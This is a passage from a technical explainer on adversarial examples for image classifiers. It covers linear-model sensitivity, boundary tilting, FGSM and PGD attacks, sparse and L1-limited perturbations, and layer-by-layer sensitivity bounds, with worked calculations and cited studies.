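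Real photographs fall between these cases, because neighbouring pixels are similar but a higher-resolution image also contains new detail. How vulnerability changes with resolution may depend on more than the data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that each class of images occupies a smaller share of the space of possible images at higher resolutions. This should make robust classification easier, but they also found that attacks succeeded with smaller changes, as measured in the L2 norm.

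### Linear models fitted to data

The growth rates so far come from assumptions about the weights, but in linear regression the trained weights can be derived mathematically. The model predicts a number y as a weighted sum w·x, so it behaves like a unit without an activation function and has sensitivity ‖w‖₁.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, start from the worst-case squared error for a single input. The attacker pushes the prediction further from y by ε‖w‖₁, which gives

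(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

Let R be the model's average squared error without an attack. Ribeiro and Schön show that the average squared error under attack is between R + ε²‖w‖₁² and 2(R + ε²‖w‖₁²). So if R stays small as inputs are added, the error under attack grows without limit exactly when ε‖w‖₁ does.

In the paper's example, each of n inputs is (y + noise)/√n, where the noise has variance 1 and is independent for each input. (The printed definition inverts the scale factor, but the stated results require this version.) With a weight of 1/√n on every input, the prediction is y plus the average of the noise, so R = 1/n and the model becomes more accurate on ordinary data as n grows. But the L1 norm of the weights is √n, so the error under attack is at least ε²n, and the model becomes less accurate under attack as inputs are added.

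This growth comes entirely from dividing the inputs by √n. Without that division, each input would be y + noise, the weights would be 1/n, and their L1 norm would be 1 for every n. The division keeps the input's Euclidean length roughly constant, but it makes each value smaller while the attacker's budget stays the same. Ribeiro and Schön show that shrinking the inputs by some factor is equivalent to enlarging the budget by that factor. They argue that influential examples, including the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, contain the same mismatch, often without making it explicit. For images, the division seems hard to justify, since the range from black to white doesn't shrink when a picture has more pixels.

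#### The minimum-norm fit

The example uses weights chosen with knowledge of how the data are generated. A model trained on N examples has to estimate its weights, and when n is larger than N, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. A standard choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest L2 norm.

Ribeiro and Schön analyse this fit for inputs with variance 1 and no preferred direction, and for correct weights whose L2 norm doesn't change with n. They prove that, with high probability, the L2 norm of the fitted weights is at most of order √(N/n), where N is the number of training examples, so it shrinks as inputs are added. Multiplying by √n gives an upper limit of order √N for the L1 norm. The sensitivity of the fitted model therefore doesn't grow with n, although the limit rises with N.

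Ribeiro and Schön conjecture, but do not prove, that the L1 norm stays near this limit instead of shrinking too. In supporting simulations with noise-free training data, the L1 norm was about 0.8√N times the L2 norm of the correct weights. The factor of 0.8 is plausible because it matches the value for Gaussian weights, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Rescaling the inputs also changes the result here. Dividing them by √n multiplies the fitted weights by √n, so the L1 norm should grow as √n if the conjecture is right. Dividing by √(log n), which keeps the largest input value roughly constant, should make it grow only as √(log n). Ribeiro and Schön ran simulations with 200 training examples, whose inputs were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables. The error under infinity-norm attack grew linearly with n when the inputs were divided by √n, but stayed almost constant when they were divided by √(log n).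 The error under L2 attack fell in both cases.

Noise in the training data can be a separate source of sensitivity, because an exact fit reproduces the noise. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that a minimum-norm fit can have nearly optimal ordinary error while its error under attack grows without limit, and attributes this to the large Lipschitz constant needed to fit the noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, point out that such results depend heavily on the assumed data and the linear model. They prove that when the true function is smooth, every method that fits noisy data exactly, linear or not, has suboptimal error under attack. More training data can make these methods less robust.

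#### Fits that penalise large weights

The training method can also limit the weights directly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared L2 norm, and lasso adds one on the L1 norm. Adversarial training minimises the model's error on attacked versions of the training examples.

Ribeiro and Schön compared these methods in simulations with inputs divided by √n. With ridge regression, the L1 norm of the weights grew with n no matter how strong the penalty was. A strong enough lasso penalty brought it to zero for large n, and infinity-norm adversarial training gave similar results. But a model whose weights are all zero makes the same prediction for every input, so this isn't much of a success.

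Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove an upper limit for adversarial training. Let w* be the correct weights, ŵ the fitted ones and v the average absolute noise in the training targets. For infinity-norm attacks, and a training budget ε above a certain threshold, their bound becomes

‖ŵ‖₁ ≤ (3 + ε‖w*‖₁/v) ‖w*‖₁.

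If ‖w*‖₁ = 2, v = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the fitted L1 norm is at most 6.8. Adding irrelevant inputs, whose correct weights are zero, doesn't change this bound. It can raise the threshold for ε, which depends on how strongly the noise aligns by chance with any one input. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the increase is at most of order √(log n). Stefansson and colleagues also prove that all-zero weights become optimal when the budget is large enough, which is consistent with the earlier simulations.

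Some of the L1 norm may reflect what the model has learned correctly. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) considers only perturbations that leave the correct classifier's weighted sum unchanged. For infinity-norm attacks, this restriction replaces ‖ŵ‖₁ with the L1 distance from ŵ to the nearest multiple of the correct weights. If ŵ is a mixture of the correct weights and random errors of fixed typical size, that distance still grows in proportion to n. Vilucchio and colleagues note that sparse weights can behave differently, because only the inputs that the model uses can add to this distance.

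## Does a higher sensitivity make a wrong classification easier to cause?

A higher sensitivity does not necessarily make a wrong classification easier to cause. To cause one, the attacker has to push the pre-activation z past a threshold, so the starting distance from that threshold matters as much as how far the attacker can move z.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A linear classifier for two classes is a single unit that chooses one class if z = w·x + b is positive and the other if it is negative. A sigmoid activation doesn't change the choice, because the sigmoid's output is above 0.5 exactly when z is positive. The inputs with z = 0 form the decision boundary.

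To reach the boundary from x, the attacker has to change z by |w·x + b|. A budget of ε changes z by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the smallest sufficient budget is

ε* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the same expression for the infinity-norm distance from an input to a linear boundary. The four-input unit from the earlier example has z = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 4, so ε* = 0.25.

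Sensitivity is only the denominator of ε*, so raising it doesn't lower ε* if z grows by the same factor. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by 10 raises the unit's sensitivity from 4 to 40, but it also raises z from 1 to 10, and ε* is still 0.25. The boundary doesn't move, so every input keeps its class. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, make the same point with Euclidean distance, where z is the distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖₂. The error rate doesn't depend on that factor, but the loss functions used in training do.

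Rescaling does not make a wrong classification easier to cause, but it does make a confident one easier. Suppose an attacker wants a sigmoid unit to give the wrong class a probability of 95%, which requires z = −2.94. From z = 1 with ‖w‖₁ = 4, the attacker needs a budget of 3.94/4, or about 0.99. After the tenfold rescaling, z starts at 10 and ‖w‖₁ is 40, so the budget falls to 12.94/40, or about 0.32.

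### Does the activation grow too?

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear-growth argument by Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that the activation w·x also grows linearly with n, "provided that the weight and pixel distributions in w and x stay unchanged". The ratio of the attacker's shift to the activation then stays constant, so extra inputs give the attacker no advantage.

They tested this on the 3s and 7s in MNIST, using the original 28 × 28 images and versions enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation. They added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. On each set they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Tanay and Griffin then moved the test digits along the weight vector until 99% were misclassified, and measured the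 perturbation in the L2 norm. Dividing that norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change per pixel:

| Image size | Inputs | L2 norm of the perturbation | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 31 | 0.16 |

With 51 times as many inputs, the attacker had to change each pixel by about the same amount as before.

The test used the L2 norm, but the result should carry over to the infinity norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proves that for a linear classifier, switching from the L2 norm to the infinity norm multiplies every distance to the boundary by ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. Tanay and Griffin report that the two weight vectors look very similar as pictures. If so, this factor shrinks as 1/√n, as does the factor that converts an L2 distance to a root-mean-square change per pixel. The largest change to any pixel must be at least as large as the root-mean-square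 change. This fits the result of Goodfellow and colleagues for logistic regression on the original 3s and 7s, where changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Tanay and Griffin with disproving the prediction that effects worsen in higher dimensions. One pair of classifiers is too little evidence for that conclusion. Interpolated pixels are nearly copies of their neighbours, and copied inputs need not raise the ratio.

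### Two classes without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem to show that linearity doesn't always lead to adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, and its weights were near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right.

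If the weights are exactly 0 and 1, their L1 norm is 5,000, so a ReLU unit with these weights would be extremely sensitive. But z is 2,500 away from the boundary for every image, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is ε* = 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. A perturbation of that size turns the right half of the image mid-grey, which a person would also place between the two classes. Doubling it produces a genuine image of the other class. With larger images, the unit would be more sensitive, but ε* would stay the same.

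This counterexample refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not their weaker claim that a linear model can have them if it has enough inputs.

### When the weights and the input are unrelated

The objection depends on w·x growing in proportion to n. That happens when the weights are aligned with the input, so that the products wᵢxᵢ mostly have the same sign. In the half-noisy images, for example, every pixel on the right contributes equally to the decision. The SVM weights for MNIST are also aligned with the data. Tanay and Griffin show that they resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7.

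If the weights have random signs unrelated to the image, most of the products cancel, as they do at initialisation, and w·x typically has size

√n × (root-mean-square weight) × (root-mean-square input),

while the attacker's shift is still ε‖w‖₁, which is proportional to n. For Gaussian weights, whose average absolute value is 0.80 times their root mean square, the ratio of the shift to a typical pre-activation is

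0.80 × ε√n / (root-mean-square input).

The size of the weights has cancelled out. The table applies this to newly initialised weights with variance 2/n, no bias, inputs with a root mean square of 0.5, and a budget of 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit pixel:

| | n = 784 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's shift, ε‖w‖₁ | 0.99 | 13.7 |
| Typical pre-activation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 19 |
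| Budget needed for a typical pre-activation | 5.7 steps | 0.4 steps |

At n = 784, the attacker can change the sign of z for about 84% of such random units. At n = 150,528, the attacker can do so for almost all of them, typically by changing each pixel by less than half a step. With the half-noisy images, by contrast, a budget of 8/255 covers about 6% of the distance to the boundary at any image size.

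The same cancellation occurs under the L2 norm. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri note that the output of a linear function with a randomly chosen direction is usually far smaller than the product of the lengths of w and x, so a relatively small perturbation can reverse its sign. They trace the observation to *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), Montanari and Wu show that for most inputs of length √n, a change of length about 1 is enough to reverse the sign. With 150,528 inputs, that is about 0.3% of the input's length.

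Dube (2018) overlooks this case in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*. Dube agrees with the objection, arguing that w·x grows with n because w and x both get longer. But longer vectors don't guarantee a proportionally larger w·x, because the terms can cancel. Dube also states as a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples under any p-norm limit. The proof shows only that the distances from all possible inputs to the boundary include every positive number, which is true of any boundary, including one that passes very close to every real image.

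A unit with random weights classifies no better than chance, so changing its decision doesn't show that a useful classifier is fragile. Training normally aligns the weights somewhat with the differences between the classes.

### A constant ratio can still favour the attacker

Even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee a large ε*. Suppose each pixel averages 0.52 in one class and 0.48 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. A classifier that uses one pixel is right only 54% of the time, but one that weights 784 pixels equally averages out most of the noise and is right about 99.7% of the time.

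For an average image of either class, ε* is 0.02 regardless of the number of pixels, so the attacker gains nothing from extra pixels, as Tanay and Griffin say. However, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is larger than ε*, and at n = 784 it is enough to misclassify about 94% of the images. The classifier is accurate because it has many inputs, even though the difference at each pixel is smaller than the attacker's budget.

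So the size of ε* depends on how much the classes differ at each input, which a constant ratio does not determine. In the half-noisy images, the classes differ by the full range from black to white.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation of adversarial examples. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary tilted to run almost alongside these images can separate the two classes correctly and still lie very close to them. A small step off the thin part then crosses the boundary.

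The construction is simple for a linear classifier. Suppose u is a direction in which the images don't vary at all, with u·x = 0 for every image x. Adding k copies of u to the weights gives

(w + ku)·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x.

As k increases, every image keeps its pre-activation and its class, but ‖w + ku‖₁ grows without limit, so ε* approaches zero. Here a higher sensitivity does make a wrong classification easier to cause, because the numerator of ε* stays fixed. For example, the top left pixel of an MNIST image is always 0, so giving it a weight of 1,000 doesn't change z for any digit. But an attacker can then take a digit from z = −5 to the boundary by raising that pixel to 0.005.

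Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the construction to a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s. They set u to the direction in which the training images vary least and raised k from 0 to 100. The error rate stayed at 2.0%, but the perturbations needed to make the model confidently classify a 3 as a 7 kept shrinking.

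The images can vary slightly in the chosen direction. In the 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin consider Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points.

#### Why would a boundary tilt?

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training examples. They measure it by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average image. If i and j are the two average images and the classes are equally large, the average L2 distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

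½‖j − i‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle. The distance is largest at θ = 0 and approaches zero as θ approaches 90°. Under the infinity norm, the corresponding average is w·(j − i)/(2‖w‖₁), which the angle alone doesn't determine.

To test the explanation, they replaced 5% of the half-noisy images with pure noise, so no classifier could get an error rate below 2.5% on new images. An SVM with a suitable penalty on large weights ignored most of the corrupted examples, and its angle was only 3°. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image and its angle was 87°. At that angle, the average distance to the boundary is about 5% of the maximum, and barely visible perturbations changed the class. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference.

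The result was similar for the 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty, the angle rose from 4° to 83°. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so the most tilted boundaries were also less accurate on ordinary images.

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs even if its decision boundary is severely tilted. One SVM was trained on data rescaled so that every direction had the same variance, which gives the directions of least variation disproportionate weight. Its error rate was 1.5%, but perturbations with an L2 norm of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. The penalty on large weights didn't prevent this because it applied to the rescaled data instead of the original pixels.

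*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a related explanation and points out that boundary tilting describes simple settings with two classes in two clusters. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that something similar happens in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on the idea and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

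#### Does tilting depend on the number of inputs?

Tanay and Griffin (2018) argue that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, "independently of the image space dimension", and their simplest illustration has only two dimensions. But extra inputs can add directions in which the data hardly vary, which gives the boundary more ways to tilt. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) cites earlier work in which vulnerability increased with the number of directions perpendicular to the data.

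The enlarged MNIST digits show that such directions are not enough to make a wrong classification easier to cause. Interpolation added more than 39,000 dimensions that contained little besides weak noise, yet the SVM's weights still looked like those for the small images, and the change per pixel needed to cause a wrong classification stayed the same. Deep networks do become easier to attack at higher resolutions, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

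## Why do small changes spread over many inputs have a large effect?

Small changes spread over many inputs have a large effect when they all push the pre-activation z the same way. Each change shifts z only a little, but an attacker can change every input, and the shifts add up. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel.

### Five perturbations with the same budget

Suppose a unit has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. If each input can change by at most 0.1, changing one input moves z by at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The sign perturbation gives all 784 contributions the same sign, so z moves by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. This can raise a sigmoid unit's output from 0.12 to 0.88.

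If each input instead rises or falls by 0.1 at random, each contribution still has size 0.005, but about half are positive and half negative. The expected change in z is zero, and its standard deviation is √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. The sign perturbation changes z by 28 times that standard deviation, so random noise will almost never come close. In general, random noise of ±ε typically changes z by about ε‖w‖₂, while the sign perturbation changes it by ε‖w‖₁. With n weights of equal size, the sign perturbation's effect is √n times as large.

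An attacker doesn't need every sign to be right. If a share p of the signs is correct, the change in z is (2p − 1) × 3.92. With 60% correct, the change is 0.78, which is still more than five standard deviations of the noise.

An attacker who can change only k inputs does best to change those with the largest absolute weights, which moves z by ε times the sum of those absolute weights. When all the weights have the same size, changing a tenth of the inputs has a tenth of the effect of changing them all. When the weights are Gaussian, it has about 26% of the effect, because the largest tenth of the weights makes up that share of the L1 norm.

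Changing each input in proportion to its weight is the best strategy under an L2 limit, but under an infinity-norm limit it leaves most of the allowed change unused. The input with the largest weight can move by at most ε, and every other input then moves by less. Among 784 Gaussian weights, the largest magnitude is typically about 3.3 standard deviations and the average magnitude is 0.8, so the average input moves by only 0.24ε. The change in z is about 38% of the change from the sign perturbation. For 150,528 inputs, the largest magnitude is further from the average, and the percentage falls to about 27%.

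The table gives the change in z for both kinds of weights, with n = 784 and ε = 0.1:

| Perturbation | Weights of ±0.05 | Gaussian weights, average size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign perturbation | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Change proportional to the weights | 3.92 | 1.5 |
| Sign perturbation on the 78 largest weights | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| Sign perturbation on 78 random inputs | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Random ±ε (standard deviation) | 0.14 | 0.18 |

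### The fast gradient sign method

Near any given input, a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum. To apply the sign perturbation to a network, an attacker needs a substitute for the sum's weights.

Training relies on a loss function J, which is large when the network's output is wrong. The gradient of J with respect to the input, ∇J(x), lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. For a small change δ, the first-order approximation is

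J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x)·δ.

The last term has the same form as w·δ, with the gradient in place of the weights. Under this approximation, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most is ε·sign(∇J(x)), and the predicted rise is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adding this perturbation to the input and called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also gives the gradient with respect to the input in a single pass.

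They expected it to work on non-linear networks because designers favour units that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. Their 2014 results on MNIST, with ε = 0.25, were:

| Model | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s and 7s only | 99% (1.6% without an attack) | not given |
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
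| Maxout network trained with random ±ε noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise from −ε to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |

A softmax classifier computes one weighted sum for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, after preprocessing that gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

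The last two rows of the table show that training on noisy images barely helped. The calculation for one unit suggests that this is because noise moves z much less than the attack does, so noisy training images contain almost nothing that resembles the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues give a general version of this reason, which is that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero. They add that the noise often leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

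FGSM perturbations also fooled networks they were not computed for. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the averaged output of twelve maxout networks, its error rate was 91.1%. When they computed the perturbation from only one of the twelve, the error rate was still 87.9%. They suggest that networks trained for the same task learn something close to the same linear classifier, and that a perturbation only has to point roughly the right way. The 60% example above makes this plausible, since an attacker using a substitute network can get many signs wrong and still produce a large shift. They also took images altered to fool a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't account for every shared mistake.

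### Iterated attacks

FGSM uses the gradient at the original input, but in a network the gradient can change as the perturbation grows. The iterated form, I-FGSM, therefore divides the perturbation into M steps of size ε/M and recalculates the gradient's sign before each step. On a single sigmoid unit, both methods give the same perturbation because the gradient's sign is the same at every input.

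Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows longer steps. After each step it projects the result back into the box, which for the infinity norm means clipping every input to within ε of its original value. An attacker usually starts from a random point in the box and may repeat the search from several starting points. The standard version for the infinity norm steps along the sign of the gradient rather than the gradient itself, as in the implementation by Godfrey and colleagues in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*.

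Even sign steps can leave part of the budget unused if they are too small. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, the perturbation never reached ε, so the attacker's effective budget was much smaller than stated. To correct this, they modeled each input's steps as a random walk, calculated the step size at which the largest component would reach ε by the end, then used twice that size.

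### An attack that left budget unused

De Alfaro compared these attacks in 2018 on MNIST networks with three layers of 512 units and a final layer of 10. The accuracies at ε = 0.3 were:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps | PGD variant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |

The PGD accuracies look odd because PGD is normally at least as strong as I-FGSM. All three attacks search the same box around each image. I-FGSM had already found a misclassified image in that box for almost every test digit, so a thorough search could not have left the ReLU network with an accuracy of 67.40%. That figure reflects how poorly PGD searched the box. De Alfaro says that the PGD accuracies are upper bounds.

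His version of PGD took 100 steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, with step sizes set by AdaDelta, an algorithm designed for training networks, and repeated the search from 20 random starting points. He explains that FGSM and I-FGSM change every input by the full ε, while following the gradient mostly changes the inputs where the gradient is largest. This wastes some of the allowed change, as the proportional perturbation of a single unit does. He speculates that thousands or millions of restarts might have closed the gap, although going from 20 to 100 made no appreciable difference.

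The explanation is probably right but incomplete. AdaDelta sets a separate step size for each input, which should partly even out the differences between large and small gradient components. Steps that were too small overall, the problem Godfrey and colleagues describe, may also have contributed.

The noise column isn't a clean test of random signs either. De Alfaro mixed 70% of each image with 30% uniform noise. The result stays within the box, but on average a black pixel brightens by 0.15 and a white one darkens by the same amount. These average changes aren't random, so their effects on a unit may not cancel.

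*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) isolates the effect of using the gradient's sign. It compares FGSM with a single step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest component equals ε, on small ReLU networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Without an attack, the accuracy was 89.3%.

| Budget | Accuracy under sign step | Accuracy under proportional step |
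|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.1% | 83.8% |
| 16/255 | 29.6% | 76.6% |
| 32/255 | 3.8% | 51.4% |

At a budget of 32/255, the absolute changes to all the pixels added up to 55.8 for the sign step and 9.9 for the proportional step, or 18% of the sign total. Gaussian gradients would give about 24%, so the real gradients were probably somewhat more uneven. Without clipping to valid pixel values, the sign step would have totalled 98.4.

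Relative to its total change, the proportional step reduced accuracy more than the sign step did. At 32/255 it reduced accuracy to 51.4% with a total change of 9.9, whereas the sign step at 8/255 reduced accuracy only to 66.1% with a total change of 14.3. The proportional step puts more of its total change on the inputs that matter most. But the infinity norm doesn't limit the total, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping it small.

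Ismalej and colleagues conclude that attacks with the same nominal ε can differ greatly in how hard they are to defend against. At ε = 32/255, one group of their networks, trained against the proportional step, kept 74.1% accuracy under that attack but only 19.2% under FGSM. Testing these networks with only the proportional attack would have greatly overstated their robustness.

### Attacks on some of the inputs

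For a single unit, the sign perturbation on a random subset of d of the n inputs moves z by (d/n) × ε‖w‖₁ on average. Perturbing a tenth of the inputs should therefore have the same average effect as perturbing all of them with a tenth of the budget ε. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether this also holds for trained networks in their subspace experiments.

In one set of experiments, PGD changed only a random subset of each image's input values, with many subset sizes d and many infinity-norm limits ε. Its success rate depended almost entirely on ε × d/n, where n is the total number of input values. Plotted against this product, the success curves for different values of d nearly coincided. This was true of a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST.

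The exponent of d/n depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the curves coincided when plotted against ε × √(d/n). This also follows from the linear model, because the shift is ε times the L2 norm of the available weights, which grows with the square root of their number. Under an L1 limit, the pattern held only partly. The best L1 attack on a linear unit changes only one input, so its effect depends on the largest available weight rather than the number of weights.

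Godfrey and colleagues see this as support for the view that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions. The evidence is good because the linear model predicts different exponents for the infinity and L2 norms, and the experiments match both. Some explanations based purely on high-dimensional geometry match the experiments less well. For example, the analysis by Shafahi and colleagues would suggest that the number of available inputs makes no difference under either norm. But that analysis was meant to show that adversarial examples exist, and it relies on a series of inequalities, so Godfrey and colleagues don't claim to have refuted it.

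They also found that the success rate fell substantially only when the attacker had access to less than about 10% of the inputs. This is consistent with the proportional rule because, if a network misclassifies most images at a small fraction of the usual budget, an attacker can lose access to most of the inputs and still cause misclassifications.

Perturbing a well-chosen subset of the inputs should work better than perturbing a random one. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves lower bounds on the success rate of attacks confined to a given subspace. The bounds depend on how well the subspace aligns with the network's gradients, and on the ratio of the size of the network's output to the L2 norm of its gradient. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary.

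*GreedyPixel* (2025) provides measurements for chosen pixels. The attack ranks pixels by importance, using the network's own gradient if the attacker has it. It then goes through the ranking and tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for each pixel's red, green and blue values. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 4/255 and full access to the network, the success rates were:

| Share of pixels the attacker may change | Success rate |
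|---|---|
| 10% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 98.6% |
| No limit | 100% |

At this budget, changing about 100 of the 1,024 pixels was enough for the attack to succeed on half the images, but succeeding on nearly all of them required changing about half the pixels. For Gaussian weights, the 10%, 30% and 50% of inputs with the largest absolute weights would provide 26%, 58% and 80% of the full shift in z. The success rates are higher than these shares, which makes sense if many images need only part of the full shift.

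Changing fewer pixels also makes an attack harder to notice. In a study with thirty participants, people judged 46 of 50 *GreedyPixel* images to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 32 of 50 for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that usually changes far more pixels. Both attacks had the same infinity-norm limit, so the difference is further evidence that the norm doesn't measure how noticeable a change is to people.

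### Is spreading itself an advantage?

Under an infinity-norm limit, spreading a change over more inputs also makes the total change larger. If the total is held fixed, spreading it doesn't increase the effect on a single unit, since an attacker with an L1 limit does best to change only the input with the largest weight. With 784 Gaussian weights, spreading the same total evenly over the inputs with the 78 largest weights would reduce the shift by nearly 40%.

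Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much less often attacks on trained networks succeed when the perturbation is spread over more values. They fixed the perturbation's L1 norm, capped the change to any single value, and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, this cap was between 2/255 and 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. This number, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², equals the true number of changed values when all the changes are the same size.

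Spreading the change over many inputs therefore reduces an attack's success surprisingly little in practice, but an infinity-norm attacker is powerful because it can make a much larger total change. In one of the ImageNet settings, an attack with its total change limited to 20 succeeded on 89% of images without a cap on each value and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. An infinity-norm attacker with the same cap could make changes that total 2,361, about 118 times as much.

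The attacker has to account for the cap while searching for a perturbation. When Shirian and colleagues generated uncapped perturbations and then cut every change down to 16/255, one attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of only 3.8%. When the same attack was kept within the cap throughout its search, it succeeded on 91.9% of the images, because it could move the excess to other inputs. Results for adversarially trained networks were more mixed. For two networks trained against infinity-norm attacks, one attack could not keep 95% of its success under any of the caps, although another attack could.

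The gradient is a much poorer guide at the opposite extreme, where an attack changes a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the gradient's predictions with the actual effects of changing one more pixel during such an attack. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 for nine CIFAR-10 networks in a standard benchmark, and between −0.21 and 0.04 for five ImageNet networks. The gradient's sign was more useful than its size. Each pixel has eight extreme colours, and the one indicated by the signs was the best in 26–36% of cases on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance.

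A rough calculation shows why the first-order approximation is more useful for many small changes than for one large change. For a function with limited curvature, the approximation's error is at most proportional to the squared L2 norm of the change. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.87, slightly less than the norm of 1 from changing a single value from 0 to 1. But if the gradient's components are Gaussian, changing every value by 4/255 according to the sign of its gradient component has about ten times the predicted effect of the best single change. This much larger predicted effect, with about the same possible error, helps explain how one step of FGSM can be enough.

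## How far does the single-unit bound carry over to a whole network?

Applying the single-unit bound layer by layer gives a valid upper bound on the sensitivity of a whole network. This bound can be far too high because it assumes that every unit passes on the largest possible change and that none of these changes cancel.

### The layer-by-layer bound

De Alfaro starts by giving every input the value 1, since each input can change by at most 1 × ε. A ReLU unit whose inputs have the bounds ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ then has the bound

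ŝ = |w₁|ŝ₁ + … + |wₙ|ŝₙ.

A layer's bounds are the matrix of its absolute weights multiplied by the previous layer's bounds. For a sigmoid layer, the result is also multiplied by 1/4. The largest bound in the final layer is the bound for the network.

Suppose two hidden ReLU units have weights (3, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the output unit gives them weights of 0.1 and 2. The hidden units have bounds of 4 and 1, so the output has a bound of 0.1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 2.4.

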